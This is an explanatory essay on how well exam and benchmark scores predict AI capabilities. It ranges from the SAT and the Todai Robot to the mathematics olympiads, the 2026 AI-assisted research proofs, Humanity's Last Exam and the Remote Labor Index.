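In 2019 the College Board, which owns the SAT, published a study of about 223,000 students at 171 American colleges. SAT scores had a correlation of 0.51 with first-year college grades, high school grades had a correlation of 0.53, and the two combined had a correlation of 0.61. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation accounted for, so SAT scores accounted for about 26% of the variation in first-year grades. The rest depends on effort, health, choice of course and much else.

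These figures are corrected upward because colleges have grades only for the students they admitted, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants, and this narrower range lowers the correlation. The College Board also has an interest in a high figure. But in a 2024 study of a group of very selective colleges, Friedman, Sacerdote and Tine estimated that students with an SAT score of 1600 earn first-year grades 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than students with 1200.

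GPT-4's two SAT scores add up to 1410. Colleges can use that total to predict how an applicant will do in the first year because they have records of thousands of students with similar scores. No such records exist for models, which don't enrol. The Maryland law professors' grades are the closest equivalent, but they cover one model at a time and are also exam results.

Researchers could correlate the SAT scores of a few hundred models with another outcome, such as the quality of their office work. The correlation for models could be stronger or weaker than 0.51. The SAT is probably a poor choice for this now. If the leading models all score near the maximum, their scores vary too little to predict which of them will do better.

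### A candidate made of separate programs

Japanese researchers had tested a machine on university entrance exams long before GPT-4. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo launched the Todai Robot Project in April 2011, led by the mathematician Noriko Arai. Todai is the Japanese short name for the University of Tokyo. Its applicants first took a national multiple-choice exam, known at the time as the Center Test, and then the university's own written exam. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gives the project's goals as a high score on the Center Test by 2016 and a pass on the Todai exam in 2021.

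Yusuke Miyao, the project's deputy director, told the magazine that entrance exams were a sensible next step after chess because their rules are less clear, yet they need less common sense than primary school does. A child who is asked how long a factory that builds 3 cars a day takes to build 12 sees at once how cars, days and the factory are related, but a program of that time had no concept of any of them. Miyao thought integrals were far easier for a computer than this kind of problem.

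The "robot" was a collection of programs, not a physical machine. Universities and companies formed teams for each subject, and the best team's score counted as the robot's.

The mathematics program first had to turn Japanese text into formulas. NII's Japanese press release *Deviation Score of 76.2 in Mathematics* (2016) describes how it used a large dictionary, worked out what each expression meant from the words around it, and sorted sentences into conditions and questions. It then passed the result to a solver, which relied mainly on a method called quantifier elimination. Suppose the question is for which values of *a* the equation x² + ax + 1 = 0 has a real solution. The solver starts from the left side of this line and derives the right:

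∃x (x² + ax + 1 = 0) ⇔ a² ≥ 4

The symbol ∃x means "there is a real number x such that". The solver has eliminated x, and the answer is that *a* must be at least 2 or at most −2. The method works on any problem about real numbers that can be written with polynomial equations and inequalities, but the program must first rewrite any trigonometry in that form.

For physics, the 2013 plan was to simulate the situation, such as a weight on a spring, and choose the answer closest to the simulated result. History needed no calculation, but a program had to use sources such as textbooks to choose among the options (NII, 2015). One way was to test whether a statement in the question meant the same as a textbook passage, which was hard when the wording differed.

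### What the robot scored

The robot never sat the real exams, but took mock versions that cram schools and publishers run for students. The mock Center Test of 2016 gave these results, according to NII's Japanese press release *Deviation Score of 50 or More in Six Subjects* (2016):

| Paper (maximum) | Average student | Robot | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World history (100) | 44.8 | 77 | 66.3 |
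| Physics (100) | 45.8 | 62 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics IA (100) | 54.4 | 70 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB (100) | 46.5 | 59 | 55.5 |
| Japanese history (100) | 47.3 | 52 | 52.9 |
| Written English (200) | 92.9 | 95 | 50.5 |
| Japanese (200) | 96.8 | 96 | 49.7 |
| English listening (50) | 26.3 | 14 | 36.2 |

A Japanese deviation score is 50 + 10 × (score − mean) / standard deviation, so 50 is average and 60 is one standard deviation above it. The robot's total was 525 out of 950, a deviation score of 57.1. According to the publisher's tables, a student with these marks had at least an 80% chance of getting into some faculty at each of 535 of Japan's 756 universities.

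On a normal curve, a score of 57.1 is higher than about 76% of candidates' scores. *The Limits of AI*, an article on the project, puts the robot in the top 20%. The headline of Business Insider's *A robot did better than 80% of students* (2017) applied that ranking to the University of Tokyo's own exam, which is far harder. GPT-4's bar exam percentile changed in much the same way as people repeated it.

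People also contributed to the total by rewriting the physics questions in a formal language before the program received them and by filling gaps in the processing of the mathematics papers. Without that help, the robot would have scored 43 on each mathematics paper, below the average student, and 482 overall.

The Todai Robot completed the science-stream mathematics paper in a mock of the University of Tokyo's written exam without help. It fully solved four of the six problems and scored 80 points out of 120, for a deviation score of 76.2. Students averaged 30.8 points. It left blank a probability problem that was the second easiest for students, who averaged 9.9 points out of 20, but got full marks on a complex numbers problem where they averaged 3.3. In world history, it beat the average student on one-word answers but got only 3 points out of 20 for an essay of up to 540 characters.

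### What Arai concluded

In November 2016 the team gave up trying to get the robot into Todai. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the robot's overall result had barely changed in a year, and quoted Arai saying that AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". Arai later said that the aim was always to find out what AI could not do. Some of the team had been more hopeful. In 2013 Takuya Matsuzaki, who worked on the mathematics program, expected to reach the passing line by starting with problems that were easy for computers and gradually adding others.

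Arai found the robot's successes more worrying than its failures. The programs beat most students in several subjects without understanding the questions, so she began to ask how many students understood them. Her Japanese slides, *Developing People for an Era When AI Passes University Entrance Exams*, include an example from a school biology textbook. The enzyme amylase breaks down starch, which is made of linked glucose, but not cellulose, which is also made of glucose but has a different shape. Pupils had to name the substance that differs in shape from cellulose. Only 33% of pupils at a leading Tokyo high school correctly chose starch, and 57% chose amylase.

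The slides warn that the samples were too small for firm conclusions. A larger study, *Reading Skill Test to Diagnose Basic Language Skills in Comparison to Machines*, found that almost half of Japanese junior high school students did no better than software at working out which words in a sentence belong together. In *Developing People for the Age of Digitalisation*, Arai and Ozaki (2017) concluded that many people read as superficially as the machine did, and that jobs that depend on context would remain safe for those who could read properly.

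The conclusion about pupils has held up better than the one about machines. Because the teams had written the robot's programs and knew how they worked, Arai could say that it did not understand its questions. That argument depends on the robot's design, so it has little bearing on systems built differently. Arai remained sceptical of language models too. In 2024 slides on generative AI's influence on education, she showed a zero-mark answer to a 2022 Todai history essay question. The answer got every century wrong and described Babur, a sixteenth-century ruler, as conquering Turkestan in the thirteenth.

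### The same exams ten years later

Japan replaced the Center Test with a new Common Test in 2021. In January 2026 the startup LifePrompt gave the Common Test to several models. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97% across 15 subjects. Its lowest score was 90% in Japanese, a subject in which the robot scored 48% in 2016. Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 91.4.

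LifePrompt then gave the models the University of Tokyo's own exam papers, and teachers from the cram school Kawaijuku marked the answers. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that in the science stream that leads to medicine, GPT-5.2 scored 503 out of 550 and Gemini 496, while the best human candidate scored 453. GPT-5.2 also got full marks in mathematics. Its lead was smaller in the humanities, at 452 to 434, according to Tokyo Weekender. The models came out before the exams, so they could not have memorised the answers in training.

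Progress on Todai's exams was fast at the end. ChatGPT had failed all of them in 2024, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*. *Generative AI Performance in Elite Japanese University Entrance Examinations*, a short summary of LifePrompt's results, reports that OpenAI's o1 was the first to pass, in 2025, and that GPT-5.2 still got only 25% on the world history essays. If that is right, long history answers were a weak point for both designs, though GPT-5.2 still beat every human candidate overall.

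### One percentile, two designs

On a mock Center Test in 2015, the robot, with some human help, got deviation scores of 64.0 and 65.8 in mathematics, which are about the 92nd and 94th percentiles on a normal curve. GPT-4 scored at the 89th percentile on SAT Math. The exams and norm groups differ, but someone who saw only the percentiles would picture two similar students.

Their other results were very different. The robot's solver could do long stretches of exact algebra, and a year later an improved version solved most of a Todai-style exam paper, while GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on the AMC 10. But the robot's mathematics program could not have attempted a history question. GPT-4 used the same network for every exam, and its mathematics score was a fair indication of how it did in reading and biology. Another team's software answered the robot's English questions, so the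 robot's mathematics score did not indicate how well it would do in English.

A student's total is informative partly because the same person took every test. The robot's 525 was more like the score of a quiz team that sends its best member up for each round. Readers can't tell this from the total, and even a full list of marks would only hint at it, since many students are good at history and bad at English listening.

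### Looking for one ability behind many scores

Researchers need results from many test-takers to find out whether a single ability explains scores on many tests. Factor analysis starts with the correlations between tests and looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce them. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. With one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If the real correlations are close to these, one factor is enough to explain them. The method doesn't identify what the factor is. In people it might be mental speed or good schooling, and in models it might be size.

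Kearns applied factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of multiple-choice problems, on topics such as sarcasm, logic and counting objects. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. One general factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the sets, and models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, tended to score higher on it. Kearns therefore calls this factor an illusory stand-in for size.

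The results support a weaker conclusion. Model size accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation fell only to 0.48, so models that were good at one thing for their size still tended to be good at others.

In Kearns's preferred analysis, three factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and none is dominant. Unlike the first analysis, this one includes size and rescales the scores to fit an S-shaped curve. Kearns also tried the rescaling without size and got almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the rescaling, and its disappearance is not evidence that the factor was really size. The method also lets the three factors correlate, so a general ability could still underlie them.

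### Mapping how abilities relate

A strong general factor makes it hard to measure narrower abilities. Kearns points out that if a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with geography trivia as with other mathematics benchmarks, there is no reason to say it measures mathematics.

Freiesleben proposes to deal with this by using a *nomological network*, an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. It is a map of how an ability should relate to other abilities and to particular tasks. The paper is philosophical and has no data, but it sets out a procedure, with reasoning as the example:

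1. Draw the map before writing any questions. A leading theory of human abilities links reasoning to working memory, and to tasks such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that two independent benchmarks for the same task agree.
3. Combine the tasks into a reasoning score and compare it across many models. It should correlate with working memory, and should not correlate with emotional intelligence.
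4. If the correlations come out wrong, change either the benchmarks or the map.

The data don't show whether to change the benchmarks or the map in the last step. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their makers seldom validate them properly. A researcher who kept blaming the benchmarks could hold on to a human theory despite any evidence that models are organised differently, though Freiesleben accepts that the map may eventually have to change.

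Ilić and Gignac tried something similar with real data from 591 models. According to Kearns, they sorted benchmark tasks into categories from the same human theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. Their general factor plus one mixed factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge did fit, but the finer divisions that psychologists draw between human abilities did not appear.

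### Should machines take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues, who published their argument in 2025 and revised it in 2026, think researchers should stop giving machines these tests. They compare the practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. They object partly because the tests were calibrated on people. They also argue that the trait being measured may not exist in a model in any recognisable form, because psychologists arrived at it by studying people, who have bodies and social lives.

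They add that a model can often look human easily. On one personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, people average between 2.89 and 3.66 depending on the trait, so a model that always picks the middle option will seem to have an ordinary personality. This is a good objection to personality tests but a weaker one to exams, since no simple answering pattern like this gets 97% on the Common Test.

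Someone who only wants forecasts can accept most of this. An insurer doesn't need to know why drivers with good school grades have fewer accidents, as long as they do. Likewise, if models with high scores on some tests reliably do better on others, the scores are useful for forecasting whatever they measure.

Kearns tested this on 19 problem sets. For each set, he estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the set to learn how they related to those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his preferred method and 1.47 with an older one, a difference that could be due to chance. Predictions from model size alone had an error of 3.56, and both methods were more accurate than that on all 19 sets.

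This partly addresses Sühr and colleagues' suspicion that correlations between benchmarks may reflect only model size and the amount of training data. Parameter counts don't measure the amount of data, but Kearns also describes a 2024 study by Ruan and others in which benchmark scores gave better forecasts than training compute, which reflects both model size and data.

However, the 19 sets all belong to one benchmark, and predicting results on one puzzle from another is much easier than predicting performance at work from an exam. Sühr and colleagues also cite evidence that when researchers rebuild a test, models' scores can change a lot but their rankings usually stay the same, though only among models trained on the same data. It is therefore safer to predict which model will do better than how well it will do.

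That is enough for someone choosing between two similar language models, but it does not justify reading a model's SAT score as if it were a student's. The College Board's correlation describes people. A forecast for models would need its own data on how models with different scores went on to perform, and it would hold only for systems like the ones in that data. Anyone who had applied such a forecast to the Todai Robot, which had a deviation score of 76.2 in mathematics, would have expected it to score far better than 14 out of 50 in English listening.

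## Mathematics competitions and mathematical research

Mathematics comes closest to supplying such data. Models' contest scores rose from the level of guessing in 2023 to gold-medal standard in July 2025. By November 2026, sixteen months later, models had solved, or helped mathematicians solve, some of the best-known open problems in the subject. Models that passed law and medical exams, by contrast, gave useful but uneven help with the work in those fields.

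### From whole-number answers to full proofs

GPT-4 scored no better than random guessing on the AMC 10 in March 2023. Students who do well on that contest go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing earns almost no points. In September 2024 OpenAI reported average scores on that year's AIME of 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for its new reasoning model, o1. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%.

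AIME answers are graded only on the final number, but contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, write full proofs for six problems over two days. Each proof earns up to 7 points. Two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the 2024 problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. However, the systems needed up to three days for some problems, while students get nine hours in total. People had also translated the problems into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

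General-purpose language models were still bad at proofs the following spring. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest, and experts marked the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 25% of the marks and no other model reached 5%, although several of them did well on AIME questions.

Four months after that contest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO. Each company's model solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. About a tenth of the 630 students reached that score. The models kept to the contest's time limits, worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and wrote their proofs in English. The IMO's own coordinators marked Google's answers. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's, and all three had to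 agree on each mark.

The public could not use either model at the time. Petrov and Dekoninck's group ran the best publicly available models on the same six problems, and the highest score was 13 points, below the 19 needed for bronze. A tester in July 2025 could therefore have accurately reported either a gold medal or a score below bronze, depending on the model.

New contests like these are the simplest defence against contamination. The IMO's jury chooses the problems in secret shortly before the contest and tries to reject any that resemble known ones, so a model trained earlier can't have memorised the solutions. Older contests are riskier, and *MathArena* (2025), from the same group, found strong signs of contamination in models' scores on the 2024 AIME. A known technique may still solve a new problem, but that is equally true for students. The main drawback is the small sample, since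 a single problem is worth a sixth of the marks.

### Problems with no published answer

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems from the research group Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians wrote its hardest level, Tier 4, to resemble small research projects. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that every earlier model had failed to solve, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and calls the test saturated.

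A model can score on FrontierMath without a proof, because a program checks only its final answer. The benchmark also relies on secret problems rather than new ones, and OpenAI, which paid for the original benchmark, had access to many of them. Two other tests from 2026 avoid these weaknesses.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the first of them, First Proof, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a public lecture. Working mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. In the second batch of ten, experts refereed proofs by four AI systems for correctness and writing, as a journal would. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

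The second test uses problems that nobody had solved. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of open questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* selects 68 of them for their interest and difficulty. Five models tried to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem for each model. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

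| Test | What the model must produce | Does anyone know the solution? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | A final answer | Yes, kept private | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% |
| First Proof, second batch | A written proof | Yes, unpublished | At least one of four systems: 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | A proof in Lean | No | GPT-6 Astra: 3% |

The drop from 97.6% to 3% partly reflects how the problems were chosen. The Erdős set contains only problems that were still open in August 2026, so it leaves out any that models had already solved. Some of the conjectures may also be far harder than anything an examiner would set, and $300 is not much to spend on a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. Even so, nobody could have predicted the same model's low success rate on this set from its nearly perfect Tier 4 score.

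### From small theorems to the Riemann hypothesis

Research with language models began modestly. In September 2025, two months after the IMO, Rybin (2025), in *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication*, described getting some new results on multiplying several matrices together, after a few days' work with o3 and GPT-5. The following year brought much bigger results:

- **20 May 2026:** OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
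- **19 July:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found using Claude Fable 5.
- **8 September:** OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.
- **6 October:** OpenAI released more than 700 research papers at once.
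- **20 November:** Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
- **24 November:** OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4.

The last of these concerns how fast the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows with *n*. The school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting a large matrix into four blocks and applying the trick again inside each block gives

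7 × 7 × … × 7 = 7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.81

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, writes that decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's October paper lowered it to 2.25. The November paper presents a proof that it can't go lower, and OpenAI reports having formalised the value in Lean. For matrices with n = 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. That comparison ignores constant factors, and Maier expects no effect on practical computing.

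The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for s > 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers and look for the points where it equals zero. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2. This is equivalent to saying that a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by more than a constant times √x · ln x.

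Alpöge worked with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The next day, volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written programs checked the steps.

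An exam score for a model working alone is a poor comparison for this result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge, an expert in number theory, guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. The magazine contrasts this with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do unaided, although OpenAI chose what to release. Tao complains in his essay that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

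### Why the contests were a better guide than the bar exam

The IMO is closer to mathematical research than the bar exam is to legal practice. IMO contestants prove precisely stated claims, which is also a large part of what research mathematicians do, although research problems are longer and may have no solution. Bar candidates answer questions about invented disputes, but practicing lawyers spend most of the week on other things.

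A proof also doesn't depend on a user. In the Oxford experiment with medical chatbots, much of the models' knowledge went unused because people left out symptoms or picked the wrong suggestion. The Riemann hypothesis is fully stated, and a complete proof of it would be valid whether or not anyone acted on it.

The most important advantage is probably that a computer can check the result. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one of every hundred attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is

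1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Lean can reject failed proofs without anyone reading them, so a 1% success rate is good enough. A law firm with 300 draft briefs, three of them sound, would have to read them all, and a clinic could not try 300 treatments on the same patient. Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but mathematics still differs from law and medicine in this way. Errors can go unnoticed without this check. According to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers in October after a sign error came to light, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

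Being able to check solutions also helps with training, because developers can reward correct ones directly, which is much harder with legal advice. In *Math 2.0* (2026), a set of lecture slides, Tao adds that mathematics needs no real-world experiments and has an enormous digital literature. He thinks AI companies put mathematics ahead of other applications for these reasons. If so, exam success carried over best in the subject where developers tried hardest to make it do so, and it might carry over less in a field that gets less of their attention, even if that field's exams were just as good.

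### Which doubts have lasted

In 2024 and early 2025, sceptics had good reasons to discount the contest scores. The AIME marks only final answers, so a model can get a problem right by spotting a pattern or trying small cases, even if it can't prove the result. *Proof or Bluff?* showed that models were in fact weak at writing proofs. This weakness lasted until July 2025, when two models each wrote five complete proofs under exam conditions.

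A second objection was that contest problems are short and known to have solutions. A student who is stuck can rule out any approach that would take a week and be sure that some neat idea exists, but a researcher can't. The unit distance result in May 2026 refuted the strong form of this objection, that models could solve only problems somebody had already solved. In June, Howlett (2026) still reported in *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* that new results challenged AI's promise on fluid equations, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution three months later. A weaker form of the objection still holds because, as Tao points out in *Math 2.0*, most frontier problems remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. The Erdős benchmark supports this.

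Contests have also never tested whether a model can choose a good problem, because the examiners choose the problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska sees the value of mathematics in posing meaningful questions and understanding their answers. The headline results of 2026 aren't evidence for or against models' ability to pose such questions, because people had already posed the problems involved. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and mathematicians had been asking about the matrix multiplication exponent since Strassen.

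The models seem to be worse at explaining results. Alpöge tried to produce a written version of the Riemann proof but gave up after more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Even a readable paper may not explain the proof the computer checked. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one.

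Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, puts AI's contribution to collective understanding near "absolute zero". In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that answers are useful but are not the goal of mathematics, and that without understanding, people can't work out what they need to know. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, calls the October papers "atrociously written" and says some are wrong, but he also finds "tremendous ideas" in them (*Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, 2026).

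The matrix result favours Calegari's view. The idea came from a model, but within weeks of OpenAI's October paper, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof, other researchers had extended the bound to every number system of the relevant kind, and Shpilka (2026) had published an exposition with an explicit algorithm. The Riemann proof may take mathematicians much longer to digest. In a blog post of 20 November 2026, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how far mathematicians had digested them, and it came last. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid flow, came first. Its three human authors had written it up readably with heavy AI assistance.

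In human mathematicians, these abilities usually come together. Someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could also lecture on it, answer questions and suggest what to try next, so a proof was good evidence of the other abilities. Tao argues in his essay that mathematicians have long used solved problems as a proxy for their other goals, such as new theories and better understanding, and that the proxy stops being reliable once somebody optimises for it. SAT scores likewise stopped being a reliable proxy when language models took the test.

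*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed in September, makes a related complaint. The signatories accept that models can solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark, which they think harms mathematics. Tao had given an example eight days earlier, when the Navier–Stokes problem was still open. He warned on the social network Mastodon (2026) that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He wrote that the solution matters little for weather forecasting, because engineers already simulate fluids well, and that most of the value would come from what mathematicians learned on the way.

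In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) finds his colleagues' responses generally positive, although they all expect their working lives to change. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) compares the autumn's results to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, and wants the profession to protect the ideas of its students and postdocs.

### Did anyone see it coming?

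Among people, IMO scores are a good predictor of later research output in mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) found that each additional point at the IMO was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. In July 2025, this pattern gave a reasonable argument for expecting AI models to go on to produce research results, which they did.

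Few people seem to have made that forecast with much confidence, even late in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Prediction markets also gave low odds of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. All of these forecasters could see the gold medals and the FrontierMath scores. One event doesn't refute a 10% forecast, but together these estimates suggest that well-informed people did not take contest success as a sign that the most famous problems would soon be solved.

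They had some reason for caution. The human pattern depends on a student winning a medal at 18 and then spending ten years learning to do research, and nobody knew what the equivalent would be for a model. By September 2026 the leading model also had almost no room left to improve on Tier 4, so nobody could have predicted the timing of the October and November results from the scores.

Contest scores and research results most likely rose together because they had the same causes. Developers trained larger models for longer on problems with checkable solutions, and this improved both. Contest problems are easier, so the improvement appeared there first, which made contest scores a useful early sign of research results. A stronger test would be whether models with higher contest scores also solve more open problems. The Erdős benchmark offers a little evidence that they do, since GPT-6 Astra,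 which had a nearly perfect score on Tier 4, was the only one of five models to solve anything, but this evidence rests on only two problems.

The sequence is also weak evidence about other kinds of work. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Performance in software engineering doesn't match performance in mathematics exactly, even though a program can test much of the output there too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but scored 164 on the one for software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

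## Harder exams and tests of paid work

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest level, so we can learn little more about the leading models from it. The same was already true of the LSAT and Japan's medical exam. A test saturates well before scores reach 100%. Suppose one model would get 97% of all questions of a certain kind right, and another 98%. On an exam of 200 such questions, luck typically moves each score by about a point (√(0.97 × 0.03 / 200) = 1.2%), so the weaker model will quite often score higher. Mistakes in the answer key also account for some of the remaining gap to 100%.

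Researchers responded in two ways. Some wrote harder exams, while others gave models whole pieces of paid work.

### An exam made of questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from classical ballet to quantum mechanics. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. As Phan, Gatti and colleagues explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them academics or holders of graduate degrees, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. Each question went through three stages:

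1. The contributor wrote a question with a short, checkable answer and a full solution.
2. Software put it to several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question went forward only if every model failed it, or all but one if it was multiple choice.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped to improve it, and the organisers or trained experts decided whether to accept it.

Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. Both were among the models used to screen the questions, and they scored above zero largely because a model can answer differently on a second run.

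Screening makes such a starting score hard to interpret. Suppose two models each answer half of a pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the examiners keep only the questions that the first model fails, the first scores 0% and the second 50%. Some of the later rise was therefore bound to happen once new models made different mistakes, even if they were no better overall.

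The exam also contained errors. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so the organisers later paid people to report mistakes and had students work through samples of the questions. After these corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts would still dispute 15.4% of the public questions, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. In those subjects the figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Some of the dissenters were wrong, for instance because they didn't know of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. But if the official answers to all the disputed questions were wrong, a flawless candidate would score about 85%.

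In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It had tools, unlike the models in the first round, and the public questions had been online for almost two years. Still, the gain is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain all of it. The exam's makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

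These scores have no percentiles because the exam has no reference group of human test-takers. Phan and colleagues wrote at the outset that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently. They thought the exam might be the last academic one that models needed to be given, but "far from the last benchmark for AI".

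### Would a client accept it?

The same two organisations built the Remote Labor Index to test whether AI agents, models that use software and work through many steps unaided, can do freelance projects. The researchers bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers they found on the platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include architectural designs, video games and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

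Three trained evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. People score 100% by definition because the freelancer's work is the standard, although a second freelancer given the same brief would surely fall short sometimes.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on six projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judgement when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The team also rechecked every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, which is more reassuring.

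A year later, Anthropic's launch post reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Scores in this range may be harder to measure accurately. In 2025, evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes per project, which is enough time to spot a corrupted file. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as the agents' work became more complex.

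### Experts, scripts and a house standard

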